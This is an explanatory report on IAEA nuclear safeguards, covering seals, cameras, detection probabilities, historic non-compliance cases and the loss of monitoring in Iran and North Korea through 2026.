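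The problem becomes harder underground, where operators eventually fill in the tunnels around the fuel. The IAEA has published advice that safeguards should continue even after a repository closes, because spent fuel does not become practically irrecoverable there. Under the same advice, safeguards would rely more on containment and surveillance once operators start preparing fuel for disposal.

### Why two devices have to fail separately

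The IAEA counts two devices as dual C/S only if they work independently and have no common way of failing or being tampered with. It normally achieves this by using devices based on different physical principles. Two identical cameras provide a backup if one breaks, but a single power cut or lighting failure may affect both. The IAEA calls this arrangement "single C/S with backup".

Suppose one measure would detect a particular diversion 50% of the time and another 80% of the time. If their failures are independent, both miss it 0.5 × 0.2 = 10% of the time, so together they detect it 90% of the time.

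If both depend on a power supply that fails in 10% of cases, while each keeps the same overall chance of detection, the combined probability drops to about 86%. In the worst case, the weaker measure detects nothing that the stronger one misses, so it adds cost and maintenance without raising the probability above the stronger measure's 80%.

A diverter makes this worse by looking for a weakness that two devices share and choosing when to act. Failures that look independent in years of maintenance records might therefore coincide in a real attempt. The calculation also applies to other combinations, such as a seal and a sample of measurements, which often have less in common than two electronic devices in the same room.

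### Can a seal have a detection probability?

Specialists have disagreed for decades about whether containment and surveillance (C/S) measures can be given detection probabilities such as 50% or 80%. The case for doing so is mostly practical. The IAEA chooses its sample sizes to reach a given detection probability, so if seals and cameras had detection probabilities too, it could work out how many measurements a good seal replaces. Designers could compare the benefit of a second camera with that of an extra inspection. Analysts who study how a state might acquire weapons material also need to estimate the chance that each route would go undetected.

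A working group of ESARDA, the European Safeguards Research and Development Association, began meeting in June 1979 and tried to supply such figures. According to *Report work ESARDA working group containment and surveillance* (1980), its aims included quantifying the assurance from C/S, both alone and combined with accountancy, and it agreed on a procedure for C/S alone. For safeguards within the United States, *Quantification of Safeguards Detection Elements* lists several ways to quantify individual measures, including performance tests and common standards that each site adjusts to its own conditions.

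Sceptics point out that inspectors can't estimate the chance of a seal being defeated unnoticed as they can estimate measurement error. An analyst can weigh a reference standard a hundred times and see how the results vary, but nobody can run repeated trials of a state's best attempt to get past a seal, or count the successful attempts that went unnoticed. A vulnerability assessment shows how a seal held up against the methods the assessors tried, but not how likely a state is to think of another.

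SAGSI, the IAEA's standing advisory group on safeguards, once offered a principle that avoids the number. Yellin and Walford, writing from the IAEA and the ESARDA working group, say the agency wanted guidelines on when to remeasure material under containment and surveillance (C/S). They quote SAGSI's view that remeasurement would be unnecessary if C/S gave sufficient assurance against every realistic means of defeating it. Inspectors can apply this as a yes-or-no rule, but someone still has to decide what is "sufficient" and what is "realistic", which leaves most of the disagreement unsettled.

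Assessors can partly address this by separating what they can test from what they can't. Suppose maintenance records show that a camera works 98% of the time, and trials with staged movements show that reviewers recognise a removal 90% of the time. If these chances are independent, reviewers would detect a removal through the main hatch about 88% of the time, provided that nobody tampers with the camera. That figure can help assessors decide whether to add a second camera or train the reviewers better. It shouldn't be treated as the detection probability for the whole store, since a diverter could use another exit or find a weakness that the assessors missed.

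## What has the system caught, and what has it missed?

The IAEA's Board of Governors has found six states in non-compliance with their safeguards agreements: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. In each case, the first sign came from something other than a material balance, a seal or a camera at a declared plant. Either safeguards deter diversion from declared plants well, or few states have wanted to divert from them, or inspectors have missed some cases.

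### The routine work and its results

The agency's fieldwork changes little from year to year. The IAEA reports that in 2023 it carried out 3,136 field verifications and spent 14,302 days in the field, about 53 days for each of its roughly 270 inspectors. It says its work in 2024 covered more than 1,380 facilities and other locations, so the average site had two or three verifications. Between 2023 and 2025, the number of seals verified fell by nearly 2,000 and the number of cameras hardly changed. The agency collected 1,165 samples in 2023 and, according to Xinhua, nearly 1,000 in 2025. The big change was in satellite images, which rose from 1,768 to more than 2,800.

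Safeguards are cheap by the standards of international security. The 2020 verification budget was about 148 million euros, or roughly 50,000 euros per field verification, including laboratories, equipment and headquarters staff. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) lists about 55,600 pieces of equipment and other assets, bought for over 259 million euros. The agency expects that, from the late 2020s, replacing them will cost more than past contributions. *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* nevertheless holds the regular budget at zero nominal growth, with no increase even for inflation. New capabilities increasingly depend on voluntary contributions, according to the IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026).

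Each year the agency draws a conclusion about each state. The table shows those for 2024, as the IAEA published them.

| Conclusion for 2024 | Number of states |
|---|---|
| All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities (the "broader conclusion") | 75 |
| Declared material remained in peaceful activities; Additional Protocol in force, but evaluation of possible undeclared material unfinished | 61 |
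| Declared material remained in peaceful activities; no Additional Protocol in force | 31 |
| Safeguarded items, or material in selected facilities, remained in peaceful activities or left safeguards as the agreement allows | 8 |
| No conclusion | 15 |

Only the top row covers completeness, meaning the IAEA concluded that nothing was hidden. It did not reach that conclusion for the other 115 states. This is less serious than it sounds, because around 100 states have a small quantities protocol, a simplified arrangement for countries with little or no nuclear material. The 15 states for which the IAEA drew no conclusion at all still used the protocol's original text, which suspends the state's duty to send an initial report and the agency's right to verify there.

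For 2025, the IAEA again drew the broader conclusion for 75 states and had not finished evaluating 63 states with an Additional Protocol, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026). The agency could not draw the broader conclusion for Ukraine, where the war kept inspectors from some declared material, though it found no sign of a proliferation concern. It could not draw any conclusion about material previously declared at several facilities in Iran.

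### How to read a clean record

A year without a detected diversion can mean that no state wanted to divert nuclear material, that a state was tempted but feared being caught, or that a state diverted some and inspectors missed it. The IAEA's annual conclusions alone don't show which explanation is correct.

How strongly a clean record suggests that inspectors missed nothing depends on the detection probability. If there were k diversions and inspectors had a probability p of detecting each one, the chance that they missed all of them is (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>. Suppose three operators each emptied some cans in a store where inspectors sample enough cans for a 90% detection probability. The chance that inspectors missed all three diversions is 0.1%. If the three operators instead each took 8 kg of plutonium from a plant that processes 8,000 kg a year, and inspectors relied only on the annual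 balance, which would raise the alarm about 6% of the time, that chance is about 83%. A clean record is therefore strong evidence against such diversions from the store, but almost no evidence against those from the plant. Nobody can do this calculation for a secret plant, because p is unknown.

The agency's managers could gather other evidence of what the system misses by arranging with an operator to hide a dummy in a store without telling the inspectors. Historians can also compare old inspection results with what a state was really doing, once a war or a change of government has opened its files.

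Deterrence is hard to distinguish from willing compliance, because the material stays where it is in both cases. The useful cases are states that wanted a weapon and also held safeguarded material, since a state with no interest in weapons had nothing to be deterred from. If a state that wanted a weapon left its safeguarded material alone and paid for a separate secret supply, fear of detection is a plausible reason.

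The six non-compliance cases are a small and biased sample, since they include only the states that someone caught, but they do show where the first sign of non-compliance came from.

| State | Board's finding | What first exposed the activity |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq | 1991 | Inspections that the UN Security Council imposed after a war, guided by intelligence |
| Romania | 1992 | A new government disclosed what its predecessor had done |
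| North Korea | 1993 | The IAEA's samples, followed by US satellite photographs |
| Libya | 2004 | Libya's own disclosure, after secret talks and the seizure of centrifuge parts |
| Iran | 2005, and again in 2025 | An opposition group named secret sites in 2002 |
| Syria | 2011 | Israel bombed a building, and US intelligence identified it as a reactor |

The IAEA made the original discovery in only one of these cases, North Korea, though its inspectors did much of the later work in the others.

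### Iraq: the declared material was in order

Iraq joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969, and its comprehensive safeguards agreement entered into force in 1972. Inspectors usually visited the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad twice a year. The main safeguarded material there was highly enriched fuel for research reactors, which the inspectors counted, checked and found in order.

During the 1980s Iraq built a weapons programme that used almost none of this material. After Israel bombed the unfinished Osirak reactor at Tuwaitha in 1981, Iraqi scientists concentrated on enriching uranium. Their main method used electromagnets to bend a beam of uranium ions. Uranium-235 is lighter than uranium-238 and follows a slightly tighter curve, so the two land in different collectors. The United States had used this method in the Second World War, later abandoned it as inefficient and published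 much of the technology. Iraq built one large plant at Tarmiya and began a second at Ash Sharqat, while another team worked on gas centrifuges and a third on the weapon itself.

Iraq did some of its enrichment research at Tuwaitha, in buildings close to those the inspectors visited. Inspectors did not enter the neighbouring buildings because routine inspections were limited to the strategic points where Iraq had declared nuclear material. Industrial states had insisted on limiting inspections to strategic points in 1970 and 1971.

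Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War ended the secrecy. In April 1991 Security Council Resolution 687 ordered Iraq to give up its weapons programmes and gave inspectors far wider access than any safeguards agreement, and governments also supplied intelligence. US laboratories had already found unusual traces of enriched uranium on the clothes of hostages whom Iraq had held at Tuwaitha. In June inspectors followed a convoy of lorries near Fallujah and photographed large components of the enrichment machines while Iraqi guards fired into the air. Iraq admitted the enrichment programme in July. In September inspectors in Baghdad found documents on weapons work. When they refused to hand the papers back, Iraqi forces held them in a car park for four days.

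The method that worked therefore combined intelligence, samples and almost unlimited access, which ordinary safeguards did not have. Accountancy did its narrow job fairly well. After the war the IAEA accounted for the declared highly enriched fuel, and the last of it left the country in early 1994. But at Tuwaitha, Iraqi scientists had secretly irradiated undeclared uranium in a safeguarded reactor and separated a few grams of plutonium without inspectors noticing. That is thousands of times less than a significant quantity, but it shows that a state could misuse a declared reactor between inspectors' visits.

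Iraq's handling of its reactor fuel is some of the best evidence about deterrence. For most of a decade, Iraq spent heavily on a separate source of uranium, although it already had nearly enough highly enriched fuel for one bomb. Fear of detection could explain this, but so could a simpler motive, since Iraq wanted an arsenal and the fuel would have supplied one weapon at most.

After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq changed course and started a crash programme to extract the uranium from the safeguarded fuel. Inspectors visited in November 1990 and found the fuel still in place. Bombing stopped the project in January 1991. The IAEA learned its full extent only in 1995, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who had overseen the weapons programmes, defected. Any deterrent effect the inspections had on Iraq seems to have ended once its leaders expected a war anyway. Because inspectors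 came only twice a year, Iraq might also have had several months to work before anyone found the fuel missing.

### South Africa: reconstructing twelve years of production

South Africa joined the treaty in July 1991, just as the Iraqi programme was coming to light. Its safeguards agreement took effect that September, and in October the country sent the IAEA an initial report on its nuclear material. The reported inventory included a large stock of highly enriched uranium from a pilot plant near Pretoria that had never been under safeguards. The IAEA's General Conference asked the agency to verify that the inventory was complete.

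Inspectors could measure the uranium South Africa showed them. The harder problem was to find out how much the plant had made before it closed in February 1990, so that they could tell whether some was missing. They approached this as an accounting problem in reverse. An enrichment plant splits its feed into an enriched product and depleted "tails", and all the uranium-235 that goes in has to come out in one or the other. The product is therefore

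P = F × (x<sub>F</sub> − x<sub>T</sub>) / (x<sub>P</sub> − x<sub>T</sub>)

where F is the amount of feed and the x terms are the shares of uranium-235 in the feed, tails and product.

Suppose a plant has processed 100 tonnes of natural uranium (0.711% uranium-235) into a 90% product, leaving tails at 0.45%. The formula gives about 291 kg of product. If the state declares 291 kg and inspectors find it, the accounts balance. But nearly all the uranium is in the tails, so an error of just 0.025 percentage points in their uranium-235 content can hide a real discrepancy, or create a false one, of 25 kg of uranium-235, which is one significant quantity.

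The real plant, however, had run at varying enrichment levels, and a chemical accident in 1979 had stopped it from making highly enriched uranium for nearly two years. The inspectors compared the daily operating records with the remaining uranium and tails, and interviewed the people who had run the plant. They had to study the records further to judge whether apparent discrepancies in the early calculations were real.

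In March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk told parliament that South Africa had built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them before joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its safeguards agreement had not required it to declare this, because the agreement covered nuclear material but not its past use. The IAEA added weapons specialists to its team, which compared the dismantling records with the uranium returned from the weapons, visited former weapons sites and watched South Africa make two test shafts in the Kalahari desert unusable.

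In September 1993 the IAEA reported that the amount South Africa's plant could have produced was consistent with the amount declared, and that it had found no sign that the inventory was incomplete. These findings rested mainly on accountancy, supported by interviews and visits. The method worked because South Africa kept good production records, still had the tails, and let inspectors visit places its agreement did not require it to open. A government trying to hide 25 kg could have withheld any of these. The calculation also could not rule out a small hidden stock, because it included twelve years of measurement errors.

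### North Korea: samples that did not match the story

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but did not bring its safeguards agreement into force until April 1992. In May it declared an inventory that included about 90 grams of separated plutonium. It said it had extracted the plutonium in a single campaign in 1990, using damaged fuel rods from its small reactor at Yongbyon. Ninety grams is about 1% of a significant quantity, so the amount itself gave little cause for alarm.

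Inspectors wiped surfaces in the reprocessing plant, took samples of its plutonium and waste, and sent them to laboratories, including some in the United States. Two kinds of analysis contradicted the declaration.

One dated the plutonium. Reactor plutonium contains some plutonium-241, which decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14.3 years. Reprocessing removes the americium, so it starts to build up from zero again. Ignoring the much slower decay of the americium itself, the time since separation is

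t = ln(1 + R) / λ

where R is the ratio of americium-241 to plutonium-241 and λ is the decay constant of plutonium-241, about 0.0485 per year. In a sample taken in 1992, plutonium separated one year earlier would show a ratio of about 5%, plutonium separated two years earlier about 10%, and plutonium separated three years earlier about 16%. A single campaign in 1990 should have produced one cluster of ages. The samples pointed to separations in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

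The other analysis compared the plutonium with the waste. The share of the isotope plutonium-240 rises the longer fuel stays in a reactor, so plutonium and waste from the same batch of fuel should have the same isotopic composition. The compositions did not match, so there had to be other plutonium and other waste that the inspectors had not seen.

The samples showed that the declaration was wrong, but not whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms. To narrow down the amount, the IAEA wanted to sample waste at two sites that North Korea had not declared as nuclear. US satellite photographs, shown to the Board in February 1993, revealed that North Korea had tried to disguise the sites. The agency formally requested a special inspection, North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the treaty. On 1 April the Board reported North Korea to the Security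 Council.

A second source of evidence was lost in 1994, when North Korea unloaded the reactor without letting inspectors select and set aside the fuel rods that could have revealed the reactor's history. The country later expelled the inspectors. How much plutonium it had separated before 1992 is still uncertain.

Laboratory analysis revealed the discrepancy in this case, with support from satellite intelligence. Cameras and seals could not help because the events took place before inspectors arrived. North Korea's accounting declaration was still useful because it stated a date, a quantity and a source that chemical analysis could contradict. North Korea had apparently not expected the analysis to be so sensitive. A state that knows what wipe samples can reveal would probably clean more carefully, or do the work in a building that inspectors never enter.

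### What the IAEA added after Iraq

The agency already had some unused powers. In February 1992 the Board reaffirmed the agency's right to demand special inspections at undeclared places, and the agency then tried to use that right in North Korea. In 1993 the IAEA began a wider reform called Programme 93+2, which was supposed to take two years. In the mid-1990s it introduced the measures that existing agreements allowed, such as environmental sampling at declared plants. The rest needed the states' consent and became the Additional Protocol of 1997.

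Several parts of the protocol address quite directly what safeguards missed in Iraq. A state must describe every building on a nuclear site, including those without nuclear material, which would have covered the laboratories at Tuwaitha. It must also report fuel-cycle research that uses no nuclear material, the manufacture and export of certain equipment, and its plans for the next ten years. Inspectors can check these declarations through "complementary access", normally with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours for a building on a site they are already visiting.

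The protocol lets inspectors go beyond declared places only to resolve a question or inconsistency, so they have no right to search the whole country. The other additions are meant to help the IAEA find those questions and inconsistencies. The agency sends samples to its own laboratory and to a network that includes 26 qualified outside laboratories. It buys ordinary photographs and radar satellite images, which can be taken at night and through cloud. It also collects trade data and published material, partly with machine learning. Analysts compare all of this with what the state has declared. If a country reports no enrichment work but its companies are buying special steel and vacuum pumps, the IAEA has reason to ask questions.

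Results since then have been mixed. In 2004, months after South Korea's Additional Protocol took effect, the government disclosed that scientists had secretly enriched about 0.2 grams of uranium with lasers in 2000, some of it to 77%. It seems to have disclosed the experiments because the protocol required it to declare more and inspectors might visit the laboratories. The system failed in Syria, which built what the IAEA later judged was very likely a reactor at Dair Alzour, in the eastern desert. The agency learned of it only after Israel destroyed it in September 2007. Syria had no Additional Protocol in force, the building looked ordinary from above, and nobody had given the agency a reason to look there. When inspectors reached the site in June 2008, they found uranium particles, although Syria had already cleared the ruins and put up a new building.

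### Judging the state as a whole

As the IAEA gained more kinds of information, it also changed how it plans inspections. It used to apply much the same criteria to every plant of a given type. Under state-level evaluation, it considers the country as a whole and how that country could obtain material for a weapon.

The analysis starts with acquisition paths, the sequences of steps that would lead to weapons material. A country with a power reactor but no reprocessing plant might remove spent fuel from a pond and reprocess it in secret. Analysts estimate how long each path would take. For hidden plants, they use a standard model facility that experts from member states helped to define. The IAEA calls a path near term if it takes two years or less, medium term if between two and five, and long term if five or more. Short paths and those that involve sensitive material, such as separated plutonium,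 get higher detection goals. Staff then set a target for detecting each step and choose the inspections and analysis needed to meet it.

Suppose the targets were a 50% chance of detecting the removal of the spent fuel and a 40% chance of detecting the hidden plant. If the two are independent, the chance of detecting at least one step is 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 70%. The agency can therefore cover a path without being good at detecting every step, which matters because it will never be very good at detecting hidden plants. But nobody can measure the 40%, so the 70% is partly a judgement.

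State-level evaluation became controversial around 2012. Russia led the critics, and several developing countries shared its concerns. They complained that the secretariat was changing safeguards without asking the Board for approval. They feared that two countries with similar plants would get different treatment because officials trusted one government more than the other. Russia also objected to the use of information from intelligence services, which might be false or selective. Australia had raised a similar worry in 1970.

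That worry is reasonable. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a government gave the IAEA forged documents that supposedly showed an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger, though the agency quickly found the forgery and told the Security Council. But in Syria and North Korea, intelligence was useful, and inspectors found physical evidence that fitted it. If the agency had refused all such information, it would have lost some of its most important leads.

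The IAEA replied with a report in 2013 and a much longer one in 2014. It said that state-level evaluation created no new rights or duties, that any inspection still had to be based on the state's safeguards agreement, and that differences in how it treated countries would follow from objective factors such as their nuclear plants and type of agreement. The IAEA still holds this position, and says its revised procedure, finished in 2024, lets it "differentiate between States without discrimination", because goals depend on technical capabilities, the agreement and the nature of the safeguards conclusion. Standard path times and targets leave less room for an official's opinion of a government. Russia and Brazil were among the states that provided experts for this work.

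This addresses the complaint about arbitrary treatment better than the one about secrecy. The procedure and the instructions for setting targets are internal, so a state can discuss its own plan with the agency but cannot check that another state's plan follows the same rules. Publishing the targets would help states check this, but a diverter could also learn from them which steps the agency expects to miss.

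The method has not changed the amount of inspection much either. For almost all the states concerned, the expected number of field activities stayed the same or fell. By mid-2025 the IAEA had applied the refined procedure to 45 states, all of which already had the "broader conclusion" that nothing is hidden. It was still adapting the procedure for states without that conclusion.

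## What happens when a state shuts off the cameras and bars inspectors?

IAEA seals and cameras work only while the host state leaves them in place. Iran ended most of the agency's extra monitoring in stages from 2021, and suspended cooperation after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. North Korea got rid of the seals, cameras and inspectors twice, in 2002 and 2009. Each time, the agency knew almost immediately that it had lost access, but it did not know what the state did next. Since June 2025, it has been unable to check Iran's uranium stock, which included enough material enriched up to 60% for about ten nuclear weapons.

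### The extra monitoring under the 2015 deal

In July 2015 Iran agreed with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States to limit its nuclear programme in exchange for relief from sanctions. Iran also provisionally applied the Additional Protocol from January 2016. Inspectors could visit the Natanz enrichment plant daily, and instruments on its pipes continuously measured the enrichment level of the gas. The IAEA (2025) put the cost of this extra work at 10.4 million euros a year, of which 4.6 million came from voluntary contributions.

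The deal also covered centrifuges, the machines that spin uranium gas fast enough to separate its isotopes. A new centrifuge contains no nuclear material, so an ordinary safeguards agreement gives inspectors no right to count centrifuges in the workshop that makes them. Under the deal, Iran declared its stock of rotor tubes (the part that spins) and bellows (the flexible joints between tubes). Inspectors checked the stock, cameras recorded production, and surplus machines went into storage under seal. The agency could then work out how many centrifuges Iran might have, including any not yet installed.

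The United States left the deal in May 2018 and restored its sanctions. Iran began to exceed the deal's limits in 2019 and started enriching uranium to 60% in April 2021. It did this openly, and inspectors measured and reported each step.

### How Iran ended it in stages

In November 2020 assassins killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, a leading Iranian nuclear scientist, and Iran's parliament responded with a law to cut back inspections. On 23 February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and the rule requiring early design information for new plants. It also stopped the extra monitoring agreed in the 2015 nuclear deal. Its comprehensive safeguards agreement stayed in force, so inspectors could still visit declared plants and measure the uranium there.

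For four months a temporary arrangement kept the extra cameras running. Iran held the recordings and promised to release them if the United States lifted its sanctions. The agency might then have restored continuity of knowledge by reviewing them, but only if no camera failed and Iran kept every recording. In June 2021 an attack on a centrifuge workshop at Karaj, which Iran blamed on Israel, destroyed one of four IAEA cameras and badly damaged another. Iran took all four down, and new ones went up only in December. The agency did not recover the recordings from the destroyed camera.

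In June 2022 the IAEA Board criticised Iran over unexplained uranium traces at undeclared sites. Iran responded by ordering the removal of 27 cameras and the instruments that measured enrichment continuously. About 40 cameras remained because the ordinary safeguards agreement covered them. In 2023 Iran allowed a few of the removed cameras to be reinstalled, but they could not show what the workshops had made while the cameras were gone.

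### From the June 2025 attacks to November 2026

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA Board found Iran in non-compliance because it had failed since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared material and activities at several sites. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the same day. Inspectors planned to see it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that day, and the United States struck three nuclear sites on 22 June. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*, a report to the Board dated 4 June 2026, the agency stopped its inspections when the attacks began and decided by the end of the month to withdraw its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

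On 9 September the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, signed an agreement in Cairo on how inspections would resume at all declared facilities. Iran also agreed to report on the damaged plants and their material. By November inspectors had visited many of the undamaged facilities but none of the bombed ones, Grossi told the Board in a statement (IAEA, 2025). On 20 November the Board passed a resolution urging Iran to implement safeguards fully. The resolution prompted Iran to cancel the Cairo agreement, according to *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (Davenport, 2025).

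The agency turned to commercial satellite images. In February 2026 it told Iran that it had seen regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored its most highly enriched uranium. It also saw activity at the enrichment sites at Natanz and Fordow but could not tell its purpose, as WDEF's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* reports.

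The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and inspections stopped. In June the United States and Iran signed a 14-point memorandum on ending the war, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). Grossi expected inspectors to visit the enrichment sites as a result. Tehran said they could come only after a final deal, according to the title of AP's *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites* (2026), and the visits did not take place. After February, inspectors reached only the Bushehr nuclear power plant, in early June and mid-September.

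On 9 September 2026 the Board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the UN Security Council. Russia, China and Niger voted against. In October Grossi asked the Council's members to support immediate access, but the agency's next report, on 13 November, described no progress. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency also said it still did not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant was or whether it contained nuclear material. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that four Western powers accused Iran of stonewalling at the Board's meeting on 19 November.

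### Why the size and location of the stock are unknown

The IAEA's last estimate is that Iran had 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium on 13 June 2025, the day the attacks began. Most of it was low enriched. The most sensitive part was 440.9 kg enriched up to 60%, in the form of uranium hexafluoride, the compound that centrifuges process. It contained up to 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities.

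This was a good estimate when the agency made it. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of the 440.9 kg, and the other 8 kg contained less than 5 kg of uranium-235, about a fifth of a significant quantity. News reports still often give 440.9 kg as the amount Iran has. But the agency says it can no longer provide any information on the stock's size, composition or whereabouts.

The agency cannot update the figure because it does not know what has entered or left the stock and cannot measure what is there now. Bombs may have burst or buried some containers. Iran may have moved others, and those holding uranium enriched to 60% are small enough to fit in a car. On 13 June 2025 Araghchi wrote to Grossi that Iran would take special measures to protect its nuclear material. Grossi replied that Iran had to declare any transfer, and Iran has not declared one. Iran may also have enriched some of the uranium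 further or converted it to another form.

Satellite images can show a lorry at a tunnel entrance, but not what is in the lorry or what remains in the tunnel. Grossi said in March 2026 that the agency believed a significant amount of the 60% uranium was at Isfahan. This is a reasonable inference from where the material used to be, but it isn't verification. The IAEA's timeliness goal for this material is one month, so by the November report the agency had missed it 17 times in a row.

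### What the agency lost for uranium and for centrifuges

The loss of monitoring did more lasting damage to what the IAEA knows about centrifuges than to what it knows about uranium.

| | Enriched uranium | Centrifuges |
|---|---|---|
| How the IAEA kept track | Reports and its own measurements, supported by seals and cameras | Iran's declarations, seals and cameras, and counts of installed machines |
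| When it lost track | June 2025 | February 2021 for production, June 2025 for installed machines |
| Independent total to compare with | Yes, nearly all of it measured before the attacks | None for machines made since 2021 |
| What a new inventory could show | Whether the declared material is still there | Whether the machines Iran presents match Iran's own records |

If Iran presented 300 kg of its 60% enriched uranium, inspectors would know that about 141 kg was missing and could ask where it went. But the IAEA has no total of its own for centrifuges, so it couldn't check Iran's claim if Iran presented 3,000 spares and said there were no others. The agency's record of Iran's uranium ore concentrate has a similar gap, because monitoring of the concentrate also ended in 2021.

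The missing count matters because 60% uranium needs only a little more enrichment to reach weapons grade, which a small hidden plant could do. Like centrifuges, AI chips are manufactured equipment, so in this respect centrifuges are a closer precedent for them than uranium.

### How inspectors could rebuild a baseline

Iran would first have to send its overdue reports, listing what it holds, where that is kept and what the attacks destroyed. The reports would give inspectors specific figures to check, as North Korea's declaration did in 1992. Inspectors would also have to verify the design of each site, including the Isfahan plant they have never seen, and seal the material they found until they had measured all of it.

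The intact containers should be fairly easy to check. Inspectors can weigh each one, measure its enrichment from the gamma rays it emits, and send a sample to a laboratory. If the 440.9 kg was in 27 containers with about 16 kg of uranium each, three containers would hold just over one significant quantity. Under the sampling rule in the accountancy section, inspectors would then test 15 of the 27 for a 90% detection probability. After such a long gap, they would have good reason to test all 27.

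If Iran had enriched some of the uranium further, the amount at 60% would have fallen, so inspectors would compare totals of uranium-235, as they did in South Africa. The hexafluoride in the last estimate contained at most about 650 kg of uranium-235. With the 0.2% uncertainty that the IAEA expects of an enrichment plant, the standard error would be 1.3 kg. The smallest loss inspectors could reliably detect would be about 4.3 kg, well below the significant quantity of 25 kg. If everything had survived intact, they could therefore answer most of the question through accountancy.

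Damaged material is much harder to measure. Uranium hexafluoride reacts with moisture in the air and leaves uranium compounds on whatever is nearby. Suppose Iran declared that 100 kg of its 60% enriched uranium, containing 60 kg of uranium-235, was mixed with the rubble of a bombed hall. Even if inspectors could measure it as well as material in an ordinary waste store, with an uncertainty of 25%, the standard error would be 15 kg. The smallest loss they could detect would then be about 50 kg of uranium-235, or two significant quantities. A state that had diverted material could blame the bombs for the shortfall.

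For centrifuges, inspectors would have to reconstruct production from workshop records, purchases of materials such as carbon fibre, interviews with staff, and any camera recordings that Iran still has. They would then compare the total with the machines they could find. Suppose 6,000 of the recorded machines lay crushed in the bombed plants. If inspectors could count the wrecks only to within 5%, up to 300 machines might be missing. Iran has typically connected about 170 machines in a cascade, the basic unit of an enrichment plant, so 300 is enough for one cascade and most of another. The calculation would also omit any machines made in a workshop that left no records.

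The IAEA had warned before the attacks that a new baseline would take a long time to establish, and would become more uncertain the longer the gap lasted. If a complete recount found all of the original stock, inspectors could be confident that Iran had not used it up, but they could not rule out that Iran had enriched other, undeclared uranium during the gap. To rule that out, they would need the wider access that Iran ended in 2021.

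### Iran's reasons and the agency's answer

Iran blames the attacks for the loss of monitoring. It suspended cooperation over safety concerns and because the IAEA had not condemned the attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). In February 2026 it told the agency that normal safeguards had become legally untenable, physically impracticable and incompatible with its security. In November it said that talks on inspections could not proceed while the US president kept threatening to bomb its nuclear sites, as AP's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports. It also objected to a US reward of up to $20 million for information about its nuclear programme, and asked the agency to protect confidential data. Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, said that holding Iran responsible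 reversed cause and effect, according to Iranian state television's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (PressTV, 2026).

The IAEA accepts that the attacks created an unprecedented situation, and Grossi has said repeatedly that nobody should ever attack nuclear facilities. But the agency says that the safeguards agreement remains in force and that Iran cannot suspend it under any circumstances. It has suggested gradual, technical steps for bringing inspectors back. The four Western powers say that no technical obstacle now prevents access to the bombed sites.

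Iran's worry about being attacked again is hard to dismiss. A safeguards declaration gives the location of the most valuable material, and two states have bombed declared sites twice in nine months. Iran might reasonably fear a leak even if the agency kept the declaration secret. This fear is a stronger argument for withholding the location of the 60% uranium than for keeping inspectors away from everything else. It doesn't explain why Iran let inspectors visit undamaged sites in autumn 2025 but, apart from Bushehr, not in the months after February 2026, unless Iran thought those sites had become more likely targets. The 2025 attacks also can't explain why Iran closed its centrifuge workshops to inspectors in 2021, though the United States had left the deal by then.

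### North Korea in 2002 and 2009

North Korea froze its plutonium programme under a 1994 agreement with the United States. About 8,000 spent fuel rods from its Yongbyon reactor were stored in a pond, in canisters that the IAEA sealed and monitored with cameras. The rods contained roughly 25 to 30 kg of plutonium, or at least three significant quantities.

The agreement collapsed in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium and fuel oil deliveries stopped. In December North Korea asked the IAEA to remove its seals and cameras. When the agency did not, North Korean staff began cutting the seals and disabling the cameras. The inspectors left on 31 December, and in January 2003 North Korea announced it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

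The agency got a very clear and fast warning. The Board reported the breach to the Security Council in February 2003, but the Council imposed no penalty. North Korea extracted the plutonium, then tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006, nearly four years after it cut the seals. The Council imposed broad sanctions only after that test.

Inspectors returned to Yongbyon in 2007 under another agreement, again using seals and cameras. In April 2009 the Council condemned a North Korean rocket launch, and North Korea ended its cooperation. This time the inspectors removed the seals and switched off the cameras themselves, and left within two days. North Korea tested a second weapon less than six weeks later, and the Council responded by tightening sanctions in June. The IAEA has not returned and follows the programme mainly through satellite images.

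Rebuilding a baseline would be harder in North Korea than in Iran. Inspectors can't recount fuel rods that a reprocessing plant has dissolved, so they would have to estimate the plutonium from reactor records, waste and whatever stock North Korea chose to show. Iran is still a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the IAEA at least has a legal right to return, and Iran says it intends to resume full safeguards when conditions allow.

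### Is a prompt warning a success if no response follows?

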